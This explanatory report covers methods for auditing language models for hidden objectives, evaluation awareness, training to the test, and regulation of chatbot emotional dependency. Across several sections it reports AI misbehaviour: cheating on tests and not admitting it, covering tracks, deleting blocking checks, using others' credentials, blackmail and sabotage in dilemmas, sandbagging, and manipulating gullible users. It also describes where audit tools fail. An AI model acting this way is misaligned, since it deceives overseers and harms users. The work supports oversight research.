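An auditor can also watch how the model answers ordinary questions, without relying on what the model reports about itself. Flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding appear in so many replies that the investigator reliably found them by chatting. Overall, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone.

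The remaining methods of questioning exploit a gap in the training. The models had learned to be discreet when answering a user, so an auditor can ask for text of some other kind:

1. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue from there.
2. In user sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
3. In text completion, the auditor removes the conversation format and gives the model a fragment of plain text to extend.

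User sampling, in which a model writes the user's side of a conversation, exposed the models that flatter Anthropic's researchers. The simulated users kept introducing themselves as Anthropic staff because the training conversations were full of such users. The investigator then posed as employees of several companies and saw that the models treated Anthropic staff differently. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another with user sampling, but rarely with chat alone.

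Interviews have revealed less about models with no planted behaviour. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each. All five broke the rules of some tasks. When asked about it afterwards, they both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

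An auditor who relies on a model's answers may pass a model that behaves harmfully, because a model can correctly say that an action would harm people and still take it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack people unconnected to the cybersecurity test it was taking. In the simulations, the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

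### Searching the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can look for the source of a behaviour. The usual tool is semantic search, which finds texts by meaning instead of by exact words. A program converts every document into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the auditor's query in the same way and ranks the documents by

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

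where a and b are the two lists. The result is close to 1 when they point in the same direction. The auditor reads the top results, guesses what they might have taught the model, and tests the guess in conversation. Anthropic found that this search and the tools for reading a model's internals were the keys to winning the game that Marks and colleagues had devised.

The search worked there because the data contained documents describing the behaviour. There may be no such documents for a chatbot that learned flattery from users' ratings. The evidence would be a slight tilt across many comparisons, each unremarkable on its own. Suppose that raters chose the more agreeable of two answers 53% of the time. Among 100 comparisons, that could easily be luck. Among 10,000, chance would typically shift the figure by only about half a percentage point, so the tilt would be clear. But an auditor would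 have to suspect flattery beforehand to know to sort the comparisons by agreeableness and count them.

### Reading internal features

A language model's activation for each piece of text is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything to a person on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few recognisable ingredients, called features:

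x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each d is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and each f is the current strength of that feature, which is zero or more. Researchers train the autoencoder to make the sum match x while keeping the total of the strengths small.

A small example shows why the second condition matters. If the activation is (3, 4) and the available features are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), then 3A + 4B and 5C both reproduce the activation exactly. The strengths total 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the condition favors using C alone. Researchers then look at the texts that activate C most strongly and give it a label, such as "regulation".

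In AuditBench, a program asked each model 50 generic questions, listed the strongest features and discarded lists with no common theme. For models sceptical of AI regulation, features about AI governance and regulation stood out. On the easiest version of the model, the investigator found this scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the feature lists.

Two other white-box tools work on the same activations. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to describe activations in plain words, and it raised the score in the regulation case to 14 of 16. Steering changes the activations. Researchers record activations for honest and dishonest answers, subtract the dishonest set from the honest set, and add the difference to the model's activations while it writes, to try to make it more candid.

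White-box tools helped only with the easier models. They raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stricter concealment training, an investigator with these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than one with none. Using batches of prefilled answers or plain-text fragments also identified the models sceptical of regulation in 15 of 16 runs, without reading any activations.

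### Comparing the model with an earlier version

A developer usually has a copy of the model from before its last round of training. An auditor can give both versions the same texts, subtract one set of activations from the other, and interpret the difference as though it were an activation. Subtracting removes what the two versions share, such as knowledge of grammar and chemistry. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), whose AI agent used such comparisons to infer the subject of a model's latest training significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model.

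The method works best when the last round of training was narrow. Minder and colleagues also found that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A commercial developer might change a model's tone, coding ability and safety behaviour in the same month, and the difference between versions would then combine all three changes. An auditor of such a model would do better with many intermediate copies, each differing from the next by one known change.

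### Tools that fail in an investigator's hands

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output alone contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Several tools that passed this check did little to help the investigator, a discrepancy they call the tool-to-agent gap. The table gives the investigator's success rate over all 56 models.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
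|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The methods in the second row and the three below it are the same, but in the batch versions a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. When left to choose its own methods, the investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

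Other tools drew the investigator away from better leads. Steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. Petri, which expands short instructions into long test conversations, concentrates on scenarios such as sabotage. Investigators who read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the others did, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri. Petri did help with one subtle behaviour, deferring to mistaken users. Investigators found it in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17.

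Sometimes the investigator missed evidence it had been given. One group of models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only handles the test cases. The feature lists for these models pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles. An expert programmer might have seen the connection, so the failure partly reflects the small model that Sheshadri and colleagues used as investigator. But human auditors also get overwhelmed by too much output. Because it is easier for a tool to produce relevant data than to lead auditors to correct conclusions, a regulator should ask for evidence that it has done the latter.

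Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. The steered models' false admissions suggest this could happen.

### From planted objectives to real ones

Suppose a regulator believes one model in five has a serious hidden behaviour, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If an audit with the 58% success rate of AuditBench's best tool finds nothing, the probability that the model has such a behaviour falls from 20% to about 10%. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stricter concealment training, the tools' average success rate was 22.2%. If an audit with that success rate finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 16%.

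Real audits may do worse than this. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely throughout training. A planted behaviour can also be described in a sentence, so an investigator knows what an answer would look like. A commercial model may have no single objective that can be described so briefly.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat. This was sufficient for chat, but not for situations in which the model acts on its own with software tools. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when researchers told it that it was an AI with another name than when they called it Claude. Because such a model's behavior depends on the setting, an accurate report on it might list its tendencies, each with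 the conditions that bring it out.

Reading a model's internals has already helped to diagnose a commercial model. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke rules in a few tests and then covered its tracks. Researchers found that features associated with concealment were active as it did so. Anthropic, which made the model and has the most complete access to it, was still only "fairly confident" that the model had been trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal.

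A regulator may not need to identify a model's objective to act. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI agents that use large amounts of computing power to search the company's models for misconduct. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. A rule against such conduct applies whatever the model was pursuing. But the learned objective matters for predicting behaviour in untested situations. A model that deletes checks because it misread one instruction needs a different remedy from one that has learned to value finishing a task above everything else.

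### Models that recognise a test

Any test of behaviour relies on the model acting the same way when nobody is testing it. That assumption is getting weaker, because models increasingly write in their reasoning, before they answer, that the situation looks like an evaluation. OpenAI reports that each generation is better at spotting artificial details, so a scenario that seemed realistic to one model may look staged to the next.

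A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and an experiment supports this for one recent model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who posts as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task measured behaviour. For the previous version, the rates were 57% and 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

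OpenAI's researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

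The likely explanation is that the models misjudged the purpose of the test. When their reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. Some models instead thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which would make ignoring a warning the right answer, and in those cases the success rate was 22.8%. The researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately, but an auditor still can't assume that test results overstate how well a model behaves and adjust them downward.

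Written reasoning also understates the problem if a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic has tried to measure this by having an AI investigator with tools for reading a model's internals review audit transcripts. A second model then judges whether awareness of a test shaped something the audited model did. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the second model judged that it had in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader can't correct for the effect without knowing its direction.

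AISI expects oversight to get harder. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to describe how auditing and monitoring might erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December, the institute's tests of unreleased models had shown that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

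Developers can respond in several ways, but each has limits. They can make tests more realistic, but they have to do it again for each generation of models. They can replay real conversations to a new model, as OpenAI does, but the model may notice the simulation if a simulated tool returns an inconsistent result. They can study real use, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and any harm they cause is real. In OpenAI's comparison, models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in practice, so test scores may still rank models correctly even when they misstate how often each one misbehaves.

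Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend that when a model misbehaves and claims in its reasoning that nothing is real, evaluators count this as important evidence of a fault. In their experiments, Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. A model that reaches this conclusion too easily is dangerous outside a test as well. This recommendation helps evaluators interpret bad results, but it doesn't make good results more trustworthy, which are what a developer would show a regulator.

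### Training to the test

A developer who finds a fault will try to train it away, and the easiest training data to use resembles the test that found it. Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect of such training. Their test placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could serve its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions 22% of the time.

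The researchers generated dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training examples also explained why the good choice was right, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much material. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

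Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training on conversations unlike the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations matched the result of 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broad audit. Two released models differ in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Even so, the researchers state that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own.

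The two threats can also combine. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined two OpenAI models from 2025 before and after training against covert misbehaviour. The share of cases in which the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation rose but stayed small, going from 0.9% to 5.5% for one model and from 2.3% to 4.5% for the other. Apollo notes that part of the improvement in behaviour might be due to the models' awareness of being tested.

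The remedy is to judge the model by tests kept out of its training. A developer can still spoil such a test without training on it. If the developer tries twenty versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on that test, it has partly selected for luck. A regulator would therefore want some tests that the developer has never run, and a record of how many versions the developer scored on the others.

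### What access a regulator would have to require

An auditor with only the public version of a chatbot can do little more than AuditBench's investigator did with chat alone. AuditBench's three best tools count as black-box because they don't need access to the model's internals, but they all require control over the raw input text, which a public chat window doesn't allow. A regulator could easily require companies to give auditors this control, and auditors should have it without the filters that companies place around their products. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes two rivals giving each other similar access in 2025, when they tested each other's public models with some external safeguards disabled.

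Black-box access will not be enough to answer every question. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors with only black-box access could not identify the sandbagging models. In such cases, the regulator would have to require access to weights and activations. The auditor could run approved tools on the developer's machines without taking a copy of the weights.

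The auditor also needs the training data, including raters' comparisons as well as documents. The developer must keep earlier versions of the model and a log of what changed between them. A regulator must impose that duty before training begins, because the auditor can't compare a model with a version the developer has deleted. To check for training to the test, the auditor needs to know which tests, and which similar material, went into training. The auditor also needs samples of real conversations, with personal details removed, to check whether test results carry over to ordinary use.

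Giving an auditor full access to a model doesn't show that the auditor is competent. A regulator could test this with a version of the auditing game. A separate team would plant a known behaviour in some copies of the developer's model and leave others alone, and the auditor would examine all of them, along with the model itself, without knowing which was which. Next to the verdict, the report would give the share of planted behaviours the auditor found and the number of untouched copies it wrongly reported as having one. Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than real ones, so the regulator should treat that share as the most the audit could be expected to catch.

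## How can a chatbot be tested for making its users dependent?

AuditBench planted flattery in its models deliberately, but in April 2025 OpenAI produced a flattering model by accident and released it to ChatGPT's users after most of its own tests had come out well. The company later listed emotional over-reliance among the risks of such behaviour. A person who depends emotionally on a chatbot feels a need for it and becomes distressed without it. Testers cannot detect this from a single reply, because dependence develops over weeks of conversations that may each look kind.

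### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

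Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that informed the launch decision measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of the release process. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but the test counted thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same evidence as the new training signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for users.

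Some of the staff who try out each model by hand reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead of these impressions. Within days it changed the model's standing instructions and then restored the previous version.

OpenAI has since promised to let behavioural faults block a launch even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It is adding sycophancy tests to the release process and an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback. Volunteers are probably enthusiasts, so the trial may include few of the users most at risk. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should penalise flattery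 that people tire of, but it may not penalise dependence, since someone who confides in a chatbot every night may be satisfied with it for months.

### Harm to two users in a hundred

Ratings averaged over all users can also look good when a model harms only a few of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how ordinary training could produce such a model. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model that played the users.

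At first, the researchers made every simulated user reward bad behaviour in some way. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users in therapy-style conversations to take drugs or steal. When a booking system returned an error, the model told customers that their booking had gone through, because customers rated bad news poorly and couldn't see the error.

The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic. Each conversation came with a short description of the user. For 2% of users, the description implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged their worst impulses. The rest were independent people who rewarded sound advice. The model learned to use the descriptions to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% while behaving properly with everyone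 else. It still did so when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about errors and started talking customers out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers let the therapy model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

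Williams and colleagues used simulated users, who rewarded some very crude misbehaviour. Nobody knows what share of real users would do the same. But their argument holds even if the share is small, and the GPT-4o episode confirms that user ratings can push a commercial model towards agreeing with its users. They also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who score its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general, whereas users reveal a great deal about themselves, which lets the model adapt to each of them.

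This makes random sampling a weak way to audit a chatbot. Suppose that a chatbot manipulates 2% of its users and an auditor reads the conversations of 100 users chosen at random. The probability that the auditor reads none of the harmful ones is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If a chatbot manipulates 2% of its users, an audit of 100 randomly chosen users has about a one-in-eight chance of including none of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor needs 149 people, or 2,995 if the chatbot manipulates only one user in a thousand. Including one may not be enough, because a single bad conversation among 149 looks like an isolated mistake. If the auditor can sample from a group in which the chatbot manipulates one person in five, 14 people give the same 95% chance, and on average about three of them will show the same pattern.

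Williams and colleagues note that the model may misbehave only with the kinds of users and messages that were in its training, and that only the developer can test it on those. For an auditor to do so, a regulator would have to require the developer to share them.

### Trials with people

Simulated users can't become dependent, so some researchers have run experiments on real ones. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT, running on an earlier version of GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, compulsive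 use of the chatbot and emotional dependence on it, including distress at being separated from it.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday might explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, socialised less and used it more compulsively, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used the chatbot, so someone whose month was going badly may have talked to it more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, notes that existing vulnerabilities tend to lead to heavier use.

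The random assignments gave firmer results. At the same level of use, people with the expressive voice became less dependent than people who typed, though this advantage faded with heavy use. People given personal topics became a little lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence, which an audit that looked only at warm or intimate conversation would have missed.

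The trial was short, and participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Participants' mean age was 40, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot, a product designed to act as a friend or partner.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial with a better comparison. The researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. Overall, the companion had no effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. But people who wanted more social contact saw the chatbot as more human, and those who did reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. The trial was small enough that it could have missed serious harm to a few participants.

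Later work is less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This doesn't by itself rule out that people withdrew from others before they turned to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds some studies that link heavy companion use to loneliness and dependence, others in which chatbots relieve loneliness, and some with no measurable effect. The outcome seems to depend on the person, the design and the pattern of use, so a regulator would learn little about a particular product from a single verdict on all chatbots.

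### Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act

The European Union may soon require such verdicts on particular products. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would set rules for children's use of social networks, games and AI systems. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it. Article 14 covers general chatbots that minors can use and "AI companions", which Mondaq's *The EU's KIDS Act* describes as systems that offer sustained, personalised interaction and simulate or facilitate a relationship.

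The proposed EU KIDS Act would require providers to avoid designs and behaviours that simulate personal relationships if they are likely to create emotional dependency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The text is narrower than her description. It doesn't forbid a human-like manner, an emotional tone or a feeling of closeness unless the simulated relationship is likely to create dependency, as Zarkos (2026) explains in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*.

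By default, a chatbot could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, unless the minor's safety requires it. Before release, the provider would have to run state-of-the-art tests for risks to minors' health, rights, well-being and development, and put safeguards in place. After release, it would have to monitor harms and respond to serious incidents, but micro and small firms would be exempt from the monitoring. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the National Law Review.

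Children under 13 could use these systems only through controls held by a parent or guardian, but parents may underestimate how much their children use them. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while the figure based on parents' answers was 26%. Among users that age, 14% said they confided in it.

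### Attachment, dependency and training

Article 14 doesn't settle how a provider would know that a design is likely to create dependency. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message is clearly harmful, and a companion is useful because it can comfort a lonely teenager. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh sees warning signs when a chatbot acts upset as the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people, but no measured boundary separates these from ordinary attachment.

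The available experiments don't establish that boundary. Zarkos cites one by Kim, Xie and Yang (2026), in which 284 pairs of adolescents and parents compared replies in a relational style with matched replies in a more transparent style. The adolescents found the relational style more human and trustworthy and felt closer to it. Those who preferred it also tended to report more stress and anxiety and worse family relationships. The experiment shows that wording changes first impressions and suggests who may be most drawn to such a chatbot, but it can't show whether the wording makes anyone dependent months later.

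The objection is serious for a court deciding whether a provider broke the law, but it matters less for testing, because an auditor can often compare two versions without defining where dependency begins. If version B's users miss the chatbot more and see their friends less than version A's users do, version B is worse on this count. A regulator could require the provider to explain why it didn't release version A.

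Roeingh's other main objection is that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, although training is often what makes a chatbot agreeable and apparently affectionate. The ban does cover "system behaviours", however they arise, so a provider couldn't excuse a chatbot's clinging by saying that nobody had programmed it. But the objection holds for audits. The new thumbs-up signal in April 2025 could have warned an auditor before anyone had tested the finished model, yet Article 14 as drafted would not expressly require the provider to disclose it. A short addition could require providers to record which user signals they train on and how much each counts, and to test again whenever these change.

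The limit on memory involves a trade-off. Memory helps a chatbot seem to know its user, and it could also store the personal details that a model like Williams's uses to recognise vulnerable people. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. But Roeingh points out that a chatbot that forgets a child's suicidal thoughts overnight may miss vital context the next day. The safety exception addresses this, and an auditor could check it fairly easily by having a simulated child mention a favourite song and thoughts of self-harm on Monday. On Tuesday, the chatbot should take the thoughts of self-harm into account but show no knowledge of the song.

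### California's chatbot laws

California has moved faster than the EU and has written more of its rules as lists of forbidden conduct. Its first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. According to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243*, it requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind children of this every three hours, and have a protocol for conversations about self-harm. On the day he signed it in October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), he vetoed it because such a broad rule might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots.

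In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which replaces the earlier law's rules for children. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, but the company publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The table compares Article 14 with Adam's Law as National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes it.

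| | Adam's Law (California) | KIDS Act, Article 14 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 | Proposal |
| Emotional design | Reasonable measures against listed conduct, such as simulated romance, excessive praise and claims to be conscious | No simulated relationships likely to create emotional dependency |
| Memory | Off by default for children, with some provision for those aged 16 and over | No reuse of earlier conversations by default, except for safety |
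| Time | One hour at a stretch and two hours a day by default | Measures against addictive design and excessive use |
| Before release | Documented risk assessment and mitigation | State-of-the-art testing and safeguards |
| After release | Independent audit every two years, the first by 2029 for existing products | Monitoring by the provider |
| Maximum penalty | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation | 6% of worldwide turnover |

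An auditor can check transcripts for the behaviours on the Californian list. Reviewers can usually agree on whether a chatbot has expressed romantic interest in a child or discouraged the child from taking a break. But the list covers only behaviour that someone thought to include, and a chatbot could avoid all of it and still become the only thing a child talks to. Article 14 could apply to that case, though it may be hard to prove.

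Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* calls Adam's Law the first in the United States to require independent child-safety audits. A US Senate bill outlined by Senator Curtis's office (2026) would require such audits every year nationwide. Under the August text of the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, the audit assesses the internal controls, processes and systems an operator needs to comply. The audit therefore mainly examines procedures, and an operator could pass it without anyone measuring the chatbot's effect on children.

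The definition of harm in the Californian rules may not cover the problems described above. In April 2026 the bill covered psychological harm that was "severe or reasonably foreseeable", a phrase quoted in CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), in which business groups complained that harm was hard to define. A later analysis for the California Assembly gives the narrower wording "severe and reasonably foreseeable", and both versions refer to harm to "a reasonable child". If a chatbot harms only the 2% of children who are unusually trusting or isolated, its operator could argue that a reasonable child would not have been harmed. Cen and Shah's test for feeds instead protects the most gullible user.

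Adam's Law requires an operator to assess risks before it releases a new or "substantially modified" chatbot. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle", and a company with the same expectation might release such an update without an assessment. Counting any change to the training signals as substantial would close this gap.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) warns that nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with conflicting rules and children with little protection. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But documenting a harm that develops slowly requires a test that runs long enough to detect it.

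### A workable test

The first stage would test the chatbot on simulated users before release. The auditor would create pairs of users who differ only in one vulnerability, such as having nobody else to talk to, and run both through dozens of conversations spread over simulated weeks, with the chatbot's memory on and off. Reviewers who don't know which user is which would count specific behaviours, such as discouraging users from ending a conversation, criticising their friends and praising bad plans. A large difference in these counts within pairs would suggest the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

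The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes a simple version of such a test (CCDH, 2026). Testers used ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one depressed and another fixated on losing weight, and asked questions from a list of 20 over two hours. That was long enough to find dangerous answers but far too short to observe a relationship forming.

The second stage needs human participants who are vulnerable to dependence. If a new version raised dependence by one standard deviation in 2% of users and left everyone else unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group. If the researchers could recruit only from the vulnerable 2%, they would need only 16 per group. Nobody can identify these people so precisely,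 but screening for loneliness, anxiety and earlier heavy use would greatly reduce the number needed.

Participants would use the new version, the previous one or something unrelated, such as word games. Researchers could also vary how strongly the chatbot seeks a relationship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that did this over 20 daily sessions by adjusting a model's internal activations. It tracked how participants' preferences changed with the setting and over time. Researchers could use this design to test whether a chatbot that seeks a relationship slightly less strongly would keep most of the benefit.

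It would be wrong to expose vulnerable people, especially children, to a chatbot that researchers expect to harm them. In a safer experiment, researchers would ask existing heavy users to stop for a week or two, or give them a less affectionate version, and choose at random who starts first. They would record distress, sleep, contact with other people and attempts to return to the original chatbot. Participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, described distress when a companion's behaviour changed. Researchers should exclude anyone who uses the chatbot to cope with thoughts of suicide, or have a counsellor on call for them.

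People may miss a chatbot because it is useful, as they would a good dictionary, so missing it doesn't prove dependence. The comparison with word games helps distinguish dependence from usefulness, as does asking whether people had wanted to cut down and failed, and whether they saw more of their friends during the break.

The final stage would follow new users from their first day for at least six months, because four weeks is too short to tell a novelty from a habit. Researchers would have to follow up with those who drop out, who may be the people the chatbot hurt most or those who no longer need it. The provider may replace the model during those six months, so it should log which version each participant used, and researchers should enrol a new group whenever the training signals change. The results for an old version would arrive too late to stop its release, but they could show which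 results from the first two stages had predicted harm, and researchers could use that to improve the tests for the next version.

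## Who has to prove safety or harm, and how much turns on it?

Suppose a law allows compulsive use among at most 1% of a platform's users. An auditor finds 12 compulsive users in a random sample of 1,000. That rate of 1.2% looks like a breach, but another sample of 1,000 might have contained 8 or 17. Statisticians express this uncertainty with 95% bounds, which here are about 0.7% and 1.9%. If the true rate were below the lower bound, an audit would find 12 or more cases less than 5% of the time, and if it were above the upper bound, an audit would find 12 or fewer less than 5% of the time. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere in between.

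A regulator who has to prove that the rate exceeds the 1% limit fails, because a rate of 0.7% is still plausible. A platform that has to prove that its rate is within the limit also fails, because 1.9% is plausible too. The evidence is inconclusive, so the outcome depends entirely on which side has the burden of proof.

With 1,000 users, the regulator needs at least 16 cases to prove a breach, and the platform needs 4 or fewer to prove compliance. Any result from 5 to 15 is inconclusive. The table shows how often a platform would lose under each rule.

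| True share of users harmed | Platform loses if the regulator must prove a breach | Platform loses if it must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | under 0.1% | 56% |
| 1.0% | 5% | 97% |
| 1.5% | 43% | over 99% |
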